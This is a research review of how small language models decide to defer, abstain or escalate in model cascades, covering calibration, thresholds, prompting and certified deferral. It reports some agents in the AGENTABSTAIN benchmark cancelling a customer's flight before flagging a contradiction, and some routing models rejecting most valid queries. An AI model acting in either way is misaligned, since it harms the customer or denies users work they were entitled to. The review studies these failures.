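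After reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness but not accurate confidence, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 29.5% of the questions right on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The threshold for escalating was confidence below 43.4%, so a model that always reported its average accuracy would have escalated every question, but Qwen escalated only 0.6% of them. Adding a reward for matching confidence to accuracy raised the escalation rate to 45.8%. This intervention on a small model shows that inflated confidence alone can produce under-escalation as severe as in the self-switching test.

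The model was already overconfident before Zhang and colleagues trained it by rewarding only correct answers. When it stated a confidence, the value was almost always close to 1.0. Across their six benchmarks, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50 both before and after this training, no better than guessing. The average gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 0.45 to 0.30 because the model got more answers right while remaining just as confident.

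In the same study, the escalation rate on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 43.6% before correctness-only training to 1.0% after it. Most of the early escalations were probably responses with no confidence score, because the untrained model had stated a confidence in only 58% of its responses. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the training destroyed a working habit of deferring.

The overconfidence must therefore come from an earlier stage of the model's development. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer, often makes models overconfident. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of that stage from the rest of Qwen2.5's training, so the claim that it made this model overconfident is conjecture.

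### Reasoning models that notice the problem and answer anyway

A model might also recognise partway through its work that it can't answer, but answer anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for this in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 unanswerable maths problems and told it to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information. Each response could run to 10,000 tokens.

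| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

In many of the failures, the model never reached a conclusion, often because it kept returning to the same missing information until it ran out of tokens. In a cascade, an operator could catch these by escalating any response that hits the token limit. The invented answers are more dangerous because they look like any other answer.

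Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed responses at several points and asked for an immediate answer. The models replied "I don't know" at least once on 19% to 47% of the problems for which they went on to invent an answer. When asked to explain why these problems were unanswerable, the models did so correctly on 81% to 98% of them. But that question tells the model that something is wrong, so it tests whether the model can find a flaw once it knows there is one. The spontaneous "I don't know" replies are better evidence that a model recognized the problem as unanswerable, and they are much less common.

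Linear probes on the hidden states also distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems, and for most models their accuracy passed 80% by the end of the reasoning. This is a correlation, and the probes may be partly detecting the wording of the problem.

When a probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the researchers then inserted a warning into the model's reasoning, instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if anything was undefined or missing, and ended the reasoning there. On a separate set of 284 unanswerable problems, abstention rose from 17% to 61% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 47% to 75% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points across the five models. Cutting the reasoning short without the warning helped much less and made the models invent answers more often.

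These gains are consistent with the models' threshold for abstaining having been too high. However, the warning also gave them new information, since it appeared only when the probe had detected a likely problem. The gains therefore don't prove that the models had already detected the flaw and answered anyway. They also don't explain the result for Qwen3.5-9B in the self-switching test, where the small model ran without thinking mode and so had no long chain of reasoning in which it could have detected a problem.

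### Refusals that may not depend on confidence

In the smallest models, refusals may have little to do with confidence. Vladimir Kazei, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and refused 147. Every refusal was on a question about an event after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. On 153 questions about obscure older facts, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never refused. For example, it confidently named the wrong person as the winner of the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony.

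If low confidence triggered refusals, the model should have refused at least some of those hundred or so questions about older facts that it got wrong. Instead, a recent date in the question seems to trigger them. Inflated confidence could also explain this pattern. The model's average token probability was about 0.90 for correct responses and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped so much that Kazei considers this measure unusable as a predictor. Both explanations are based only on observation.

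Kazei also cites research on Gemma 2 that found internal features which respond to familiar names and suppress refusals. A question about the Academy Awards could activate such features even if the model doesn't remember the winner. It is conjecture that Qwen3-1.7B works the same way.

His interventions show that refusing and knowing are partly separate in these models. When he pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state in a "refusal" direction just before its first word, its replies to questions it had previously answered wrongly began like refusals. Only about a third ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its hidden states, also produced refusals about a third of the time. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore controls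 how a reply begins and has little effect on what the model knows. The experiment doesn't establish that low confidence normally moves the model in that direction.

Developers can train a model to refuse more often. Kazei notes that Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had confidently answered wrong, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This difference could help explain why Qwen models so rarely defer, but it is hard to reconcile with the 4% abstention rate of Llama 3.1 70B, also a Llama 3 model. Refusing an open question and choosing an abstain option may be separate behaviors.

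For Qwen3.5-9B, all of these explanations are still conjecture. A researcher could start to separate them by having the model answer the 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with no option to defer, then checking its confidence on the 28 it had deferred. If its confidence was lowest on those 28, and the model was right about as often as its confidence implied, the main fault would be the threshold for deferring. If it was nearly certain of almost every answer, including the wrong ones, the fault would be overconfidence. If its confidence on the 28 was no different from its confidence on the rest, something else, such as the wording of the questions, would have to explain the deferrals.

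## How much do the choice of model and the wording of the prompt change the result?

Qwen3.5-9B deferred on only four of 1,581 items in the self-switching test, but it escalates readily in other conditions. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave it moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, it passed 71% of them to a person. It had good reason to escalate, because it correctly predicted what people would choose 52% of the time, little better than chance.

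The two studies differed greatly in their tasks, but they also prompted the model differently. Ghasemabadi and colleagues told the model in advance to withhold its answer if it was unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had it make a prediction, showed it that prediction, and then asked whether to implement it or escalate. The near-zero rate in the self-switching test is therefore not a fixed trait of Qwen3.5-9B.

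### The thresholds of eight models

The moral dilemmas were a side check. The main experiment covers four more ordinary decisions: whether a hotel guest will cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. In all four, the right answer is what the people in the records did. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models from each of four families, with 250 cases per condition.

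Before predicting, the model reads a hint that contains an accuracy figure. For a loan, the hint might be that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan, according to a simple classifier trained on past applications. The model explains its reasoning in one sentence, makes its prediction, and then chooses whether to implement or escalate. The basic prompt doesn't mention costs.

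A low threshold in Kumaran and colleagues' measurements could also result from inflated confidence. Stating the accuracy in the prompt, as the hint does, helps with this problem because the model has less need to estimate it, so its escalation rate depends more directly on its threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates at different accuracies. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation.

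| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The last column follows from the rule for an infallible human, which sets the threshold at 1 − L/W. Rearranging gives W/L = 1 / (1 − threshold), where W/L is how many times as bad an error is as an escalation. Qwen3.5-9B's threshold of 56% is right if an error is 1 / 0.44 = 2.3 times as bad. If an error is four times as bad, the right threshold is 75%, so Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini under-escalate and the other six models over-escalate. A threshold above 100% means the fitted line never falls to 50%. Such a model escalates most cases even when the hint makes an error very unlikely,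 which no value of W/L can justify.

Model size doesn't predict the direction of the error. The smaller Qwen model has a threshold 25 points lower than the larger one, while GPT-5-nano has a threshold 38 points higher than the larger GPT-5 model. An operator who chose GPT-5-nano to save money would pay for many unnecessary escalations, the opposite of what happened in the self-switching test.

These thresholds also depend on the test. Llama 3.3 70B escalated more than almost any other model here, whereas the earlier Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues set. The two tests used different model versions, tasks and prompts, and any of these differences could explain the gap. The fitted lines are also rough, because several models' escalation rates rose and fell as the stated accuracy increased, so something else also influenced their choices.

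### Inferring how accurate a model takes itself to be

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate from the escalation rate. For example, if a model escalates 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint gives an accuracy of 85%, the inferred estimate is 85%.

By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while every model's actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral is therefore the most overconfident model, and it is also among the models that escalate most readily. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% is close to its actual 78% because its errors cancel out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on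 loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

Qwen3.5-9B has both faults that the two-stage account distinguishes. Its threshold is low, and it was overconfident in nearly every condition, with gaps between its estimated and actual accuracy ranging from −2 to +41 points. If it overestimated its accuracy by 20 points, it would escalate half the time only when its true accuracy was 56 − 20 = 36%. That could help explain why it deferred so rarely on MMLU-Pro, where it gets 71% of questions right, but nobody has measured its self-estimates on that benchmark.

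The inference assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. A hint might also make a model more cautious by reminding it that it could be wrong. Its threshold would then be lower without the hint, and this method would misclassify the difference as overconfidence. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy would therefore give more direct evidence than the 201 cases do.

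### Stating the cost of an error

An operator who knows the cost ratio can put it in the prompt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju restored the hint and added a sentence telling the model that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. They tested this prompt with and without extended reasoning. To extend reasoning, they switched on thinking mode for Qwen3.5-9B and raised the effort setting from minimal to medium for GPT-5-mini, which can't turn reasoning off. They counted a decision as right if the model escalated when the accuracy was below 75% or implemented when it was above.

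| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change alone helped much. With thinking, the model made more accurate predictions but escalated less often and implemented too many of them. With both changes, its share of right decisions rose by almost 17 percentage points. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, and most with both. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, which is too few to measure small differences reliably but enough for differences of this size.

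Thinking mode reduces a cascade's savings because the model writes a long chain of reasoning for every question. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju didn't account for this.

The hint also makes this task easier than ordinary deferral, because the model only has to compare one number in the prompt with a threshold it can work out from another. The improvement therefore shows that Qwen3.5-9B can apply a cost ratio when it has time to reason, but not that it can tell which of its own answers are wrong.

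### Training the model to do the arithmetic

The same limit applies to the fine-tuning experiment, which produced the best scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked responses that all follow one template. Each response subtracts the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is above 1. For example, with a cost ratio of 4, an accuracy of 70% gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the model should escalate, while an accuracy of 80% gives 0.8, so it should implement.

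The model was trained on hotels, loans and toxic comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50. It then made the right decision every time, except in a borderline case where the two options had equal costs. It was also right every time on the films, which it hadn't seen in training, and when the researchers expressed the costs differently.

Without the hint, the trained model's score fell to 84.7% on hotels and 84.0% on loans. It still followed the template, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, multiplying the ratio by the made-up error rate of 15% to 25% gives 0.6 to 1.0, so the model almost always implements. At a ratio of 8, the result is 1.2 to 2.0, so it almost always escalates. The model has learned how many cases to escalate at each ratio, but it has almost no way to tell which ones. Its score stays as high as 84% because at extreme ratios the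 same decision is right for nearly every case. At a ratio of 4, where the right decision depends on the individual case, it scored only 48% to 68%.

That last result also helps interpret the prompting experiment. If the model without a hint implements almost everything at a ratio of 4, then implementing is the right choice in roughly 48% to 68% of the hotel and loan cases. A model that escalated everything would score about 32% to 52% on them. Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.8% with thinking and a stated cost, so when the prompt supplied the accuracy, the additional escalations were mostly on the right cases.

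### Stating the threshold

The prompt can state the threshold itself instead of a cost ratio. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested each model on the same 1,000 factual questions at 11 thresholds, from 0% to 100%. The prompt told the model to rate privately, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right. The model was to give its answer if the rating was above the threshold, or output "5" to request advice from an all-knowing language model if the rating was below it.

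This setup is close to prompted deferral in a cascade, since the prompt names a stronger model as the one to defer to. The prompt also gives no accuracy figure, so the prompted model has to rely on its own confidence.

The prompt that worked with GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on only about a third of questions even at thresholds above 80%. Most of the 20 paraphrases of that prompt made Gemma abstain far more often. The paraphrase the researchers kept gives the same instructions in the same order, with changes such as "should your confidence be above" in place of "if you are more than T % confident". An engineer couldn't predict from reading the two prompts which one would work with Gemma.

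The researchers kept the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold, where a model should abstain on everything. That test can't reveal whether a prompt makes the model abstain on the right questions. Their regressions for the other thresholds give some indication. With the chosen prompt, they modelled Gemma's chance of abstaining as

σ(−0.058 + 0.060 × threshold − 0.040 × confidence − 0.778 × difficulty),

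where threshold and confidence are percentages and a higher difficulty value means an easier question, as before. At a stated threshold of 50% and average difficulty, Gemma has a 70% chance of abstaining if its confidence is 40%, and a 32% chance if its confidence is 80%. So Gemma does abstain more on questions where it is less confident.

The stated threshold explains much more of Gemma's behaviour than its confidence does. A regression on the threshold alone has a fit of 0.342 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding confidence raises it only to 0.368. For GPT-4o, adding confidence raises the fit from 0.105 to 0.241. Within any one run, the threshold is the same for every question, so it can affect how many questions a model abstains on but not which ones. So the reworded prompt mainly let the researchers control how often Gemma abstained.

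GPT-4o followed the instruction more selectively, but not accurately. In the researchers' regression, it abstains half the time when the stated threshold equals −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence. For a stated threshold of 50%, that confidence is (50 + 97.6) / 1.80 = 82%, so an operator who wrote "50%" would get far more abstentions than intended. With the same prompt, Gemma would hardly abstain.

Each 10-point increase in the threshold also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about 1.1 points.

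### How well the models chose which questions to skip

The version of this experiment without a stated threshold gives a more direct check on selectivity, because the same models had already answered the same questions with no option to abstain. GPT-4o got 637 of the 1,000 questions right without the option. With it, GPT-4o got 300 right and abstained on 566. If its answers to the remaining questions stayed much the same, it would have got about 337 of those 566 right without the option, or 60%. That share would have been 64% if the 566 questions had been chosen at random, and 36% if they had included all the questions it got wrong.

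| Model | Abstained | Would have been right on those: random choice | Actual (estimated) | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 68% | 66% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 64% | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 66% | 59% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 55% | 50% | 0% |

All four models were slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to abstain on, and all but DeepSeek were far worse than a perfect choice. DeepSeek abstained so often that even a perfect choice would have discarded mostly right answers. These estimates are approximate because adding an option can change which answer a model gives. GPT-4o, for example, still ranked its original answer highest among the four real options on 82% of the questions. Even so, abstaining more often clearly doesn't mean abstaining on the right questions. An operator who switched from Gemma to DeepSeek because of its abstention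 rate would triple the number of escalations, and about two-thirds of them would be on questions DeepSeek could have answered.

### Adding examples to the prompt

Small models are not generally reluctant to choose a "none of the above" option. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open-weight models on assigning each incoming query to law, finance or healthcare, or rejecting it as off-topic or abusive. This is an easier judgement than deferral because it depends on the subject of the query, not on the model's own ability.

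Many small models rejected far too many queries. Llama 3.2 3B rejected practically every invalid query but routed only 18% of the valid ones correctly. Others rejected far too few. Gemma 3 270M, for example, rejected fewer than 5% of the invalid queries. Qwen3.5-9B routed 92% of the valid queries correctly and rejected 97% of the invalid ones. It can evidently choose a reject option when the criterion is the topic, so its failure to defer must come from something more specific, such as how it evaluates its own answers or interprets "unsure".

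The researchers then tried to fix the prompts for seven models without retraining the models. They used DSPy, a program that builds a prompt from a short description of the task, first with no examples and then with a small set of solved examples chosen by automated search.

| Model | Prompt | Valid queries routed correctly | Invalid queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Standard | 92.5% | 96.7% |
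| | With examples | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Standard | 69.5% | 99.3% |
| | With examples | 87.9% | 94.0% |
| Granite 4 Tiny (7B) | Standard | 37.3% | 99.8% |
| | With examples | 94.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Standard | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| | With examples | 93.8% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Standard | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| | DSPy, no examples | 11.2% | 99.6% |
| | With examples | 89.7% | 54.5% |

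With the examples, Mistral 7B gained 18 points on valid queries and lost only five on invalid ones. Granite 4 Tiny gained even more on valid queries but began to let through a third of the invalid ones, so much of its change came from rejecting fewer queries of both kinds. Qwen3.5-2B had been fairly balanced, but the examples made it much worse because it stopped rejecting many invalid queries and gained almost nothing on valid ones.

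Wording alone greatly changed the results of the smallest Qwen model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The standard prompt and the DSPy prompt without examples describe the same task with the same four labels. The model accepted half of the invalid queries with one prompt but rejected nearly all queries, including most of the valid ones, with the other.

Šléher and colleagues attribute the excessive rejection to models not following the required format. In their view, the models often recognise the subject but don't answer with one of the permitted labels. The large gains from a few examples support this, since the examples show the format without teaching any law or medicine. However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their scores whether a model failed to follow the format, lacked knowledge or refused on principle. They also ran each test only once. The repaired prompts were longer and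 took roughly two to six times as long to process, and a gatekeeper would add that delay to every query.

### Larger models, further training and system prompts

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found little evidence that an operator could avoid the unpredictable effects of wording by choosing a bigger or better-trained small model. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because a detail is missing or the question rests on a false assumption. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Their main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which the model declined to give a definite answer.

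Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall. The kind of training mattered more. The researchers compared versions of the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of training. Training on example responses, and then on people's preferences between responses, generally raised recall but lowered it on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced recall overall.

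Training models to reason at length reduced abstention recall further. In two such models, recall was on average 24% lower than in the models their developers had started from, even on maths and science. Giving a reasoning model more reasoning tokens made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on some tests it became worse at abstaining. Similarly, when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju switched on Qwen3.5-9B's thinking mode without stating a cost, its predictions improved and it escalated less.

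A system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any question, worked better. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that describes when a model shouldn't give a definite answer. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted. If precision holds steady while recall rises, the added abstentions are warranted about as often as the earlier ones. This is better evidence of selective improvement than anything in the threshold experiment.

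It may not carry over to deferral, though, because a prompt can list the features of an unanswerable question but not those of a question that is too hard for a particular small model. The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

### Testing restraint and action together

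Any prompt that makes a model more cautious will raise recall, so a fair test also has to penalise unnecessary caution. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes that penalty in its scoring. It has 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that carry out work with software tools. The two tasks in a pair differ in only one detail. In one pair, for example, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. Every record agrees in one version, but in the other the official registry gives the year as 2025, so the agent should stop and report the conflict.

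An agent scores only if it acts in the first version and holds back in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. The best of 17 leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should decline.

The two highest scorers show why an abstention rate alone is a poor guide to choosing a model or a prompt:

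| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both right in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 held back correctly about 14 points more often and carried out valid tasks 14 points less often. If a new prompt produced the same difference, a test containing only tasks to decline would show a large improvement, even though the agent would get the same share of pairs right. The agent would be more cautious without having better judgement, though this could still be worthwhile for an operator who faces expensive errors.

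More capable agents weren't reliably better at holding back. Within a typical model, success on one task in a pair had a slight negative correlation with success on the other. Agents often failed for reasons other than not noticing the problem. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out the contradiction in the rebooking instructions.

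## Does scoring confidence and setting the threshold outside the model work better?

An operator can have the model answer every question, score the answers and escalate those that score below a threshold, instead of leaving a prompted model to interpret "unsure". The operator chooses the threshold using questions set aside for that purpose.

Suppose an operator can escalate at most 20% of questions. They run the small model on 500 held-out questions, sort the confidence scores and put the threshold just above the 100th lowest. They don't need to know which answers are right. If they do know, they can instead try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest weighted total of errors and escalations. Either way, the escalation rate no longer depends on how readily the model defers, but whether the rule escalates the right questions still depends on the score.

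### Three kinds of score

Verbalised confidence is the easiest score to obtain. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that it works with any commercial model, whereas Anthropic doesn't release token probabilities and OpenAI withholds them for its reasoning models. Stated confidence is often far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found it 25 to 60 percentage points above the token probabilities for the same answers, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. A higher threshold can correct for this.

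Token probabilities come free with the answer if the operator runs the model. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be the probability of the chosen letter or the entropy of all the letters:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is low when one option dominates and high when the probability is spread out. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.28. A longer answer has a probability for every token, and the operator has to combine them. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) tests several ways to do this, including taking the lowest probability of any token and averaging the gap between the two likeliest tokens at each position.

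Entropy over whole written answers has a flaw, which is that a model can be unsure how to phrase an answer it is sure of. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed semantic entropy to deal with this. They sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a separate language model checks. They then compute the entropy of the groups:

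SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no token probabilities. It sets p(c) to the share of samples in each group and performed about as well in their tests. They drew ten samples per question. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that repeated sampling is expensive in a cascade because the operator pays for it on every question, including those that stay with the small model.

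Repeated sampling also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) found that Gemma3-1B gave consistent but wrong answers, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and hardly ever triggered an escalation.

Mudgal also argues that token probabilities are useless in models this small, because their entropy was near zero in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and test, whether or not the answers were right. But the near-zero values probably come from how he measured them. In one of his examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that gives D a probability above 0.999 should choose D almost every time. Other researchers have found useful token probabilities in a model of about the same size.

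### When most answers get the same score

A score that is nearly constant is harder to correct. Take 100 invented questions, of which the small model gets 70 right. It states 95% confidence on 92 of them and 80% on the other eight. Five of those eight answers are wrong, as are 25 of the 92. The operator escalates every answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold:

| Threshold | Questions escalated | Errors among them (of 30) |
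|---|---|---|
| 80% or lower | 0 | 0 |
| Above 80%, up to 95% | 8 | 5 |
| Above 95% | 100 | 30 |

No threshold escalates exactly 30 questions. To reach 30, the operator would have to add 22 of the 92 tied questions at random, which would catch about 22 × 25/92 = 6 more errors. That brings the total to about 11, only two more than 30 random escalations would catch. The AUROC in this example is 0.56.

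Real small models can also state nearly the same confidence for almost every answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to state a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, they stated at least 95 for 91.7% of their answers, and two never went below 50. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

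Cacioli used one short prompt and always took the model's most probable output, so a more detailed prompt might spread the scores out. He also tried asking for one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but this made things worse. Five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the instruction disrupted their answering.

The common value can also be lower on the scale. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the small model SmolLM3 gave exactly 75 on between 32% and 75% of items, depending on the condition. Larger models produce ties too. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the three most common values made up more than 78% of responses for each of six models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions.

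Burleigh, of Khan Academy, tested how such ties affect a cascade. Three inexpensive commercial models judged whether students' explanations met a marking criterion, over 2,100 decisions, and stated their confidence each time. He chose the threshold that made the cascade cheapest while keeping its agreement with human markers within 0.02 of the large model's. He measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

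| Small model | AUROC | Distinct values stated | Escalated | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude cascade cost 76% less than sending everything to the large model, so verbalised confidence can work well. The GPT cascade also came close to its large model, but had to escalate nearly half of the decisions. No threshold met the target for Gemini. Burleigh attributes this to an uninformative signal, but Gemini's few low scores were useful, since its cascade closed 61% of the gap between its two models, compared with 53% for Claude. The problem was that the other 87% of decisions all had a stated confidence of 99 or 100, so there was almost no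 way to escalate only a few more.

### Certified deferral, step by step

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) describes how an operator can use a small model's verbalised confidence to guarantee that the answers the model keeps are reliable enough. Deferred questions go to a person. Shen tested the method on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions designed to draw out common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

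The model gives an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, which Shen divides by 100 to get the raw confidence c. He then converts c into a realistic probability using 200 calibration questions with known answers. The conversion, called Platt scaling, is

ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b), where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)),

σ is the function used earlier to turn any number into a probability, and a and b are the values that best fit the calibration answers.

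The term b in Platt scaling matters for weak models. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, only divides logit(c) by a constant. It can lower a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't calibrate a model whose confidence is always above 0.5 but which is right less than half the time. Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the science questions right, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.69. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 0.26, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03.

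The system answers when ĉ is at least the threshold τ and defers otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage(τ) = answers kept / all questions

risk(τ) = wrong answers kept / answers kept.

Raising τ can only reduce coverage, so the best threshold is the lowest one that meets the operator's limit on risk. But risk measured on 200 questions is only an estimate, and a threshold might meet the limit by luck.

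Shen therefore replaces the observed risk with a cautious upper bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If a threshold keeps n calibration answers and k of them are wrong, the bound is the error rate U at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. For 95% confidence in a single threshold, δ is 0.05. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so Shen divides 0.05 by the number of candidates. He then selects the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, the system defers every question. The guarantee holds only if later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

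With ten candidates, δ is 0.005. A threshold that keeps all 200 answers can then have at most 25 errors (12.5%) to guarantee a risk below 20%, and at most nine (4.5%) to guarantee a risk below 10%. The best model in the study, Qwen2.5-14B, got about 8% of the science questions wrong, which helps explain why no model qualified at the 10% limit. At 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test did:

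| Model and test | Error rate if it answers everything | Share answered | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On the science questions, the Qwen models qualified for the certificate mostly because they were accurate enough to answer nearly everything, and their confidence scores contributed little. On the misconceptions test, deferral reduced the error rate, but the 14B model passed 56% of questions to a person. It would have been wrong on only about 27% of those, compared with 21.5% of all questions.

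Shen also proves that calibration can't improve on this. Platt scaling with a positive a is strictly increasing, so a higher c always gives a higher ĉ and the answers stay in the same order. Keeping every answer with ĉ ≥ τ is therefore the same as keeping every answer whose c is at or above some corresponding value. Any set of answers the operator could keep after calibration was already available before it, with the same coverage and risk. Calibration makes the numbers meaningful, but it doesn't change the AUROC, which was poor, between 0.47 and 0.66 across all the models and tests.

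A threshold chosen on one kind of question may also fail on another. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to the misconceptions test, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points before calibration. An operator whose users start asking different questions would have to set the threshold again.

### Option probabilities against stated confidence

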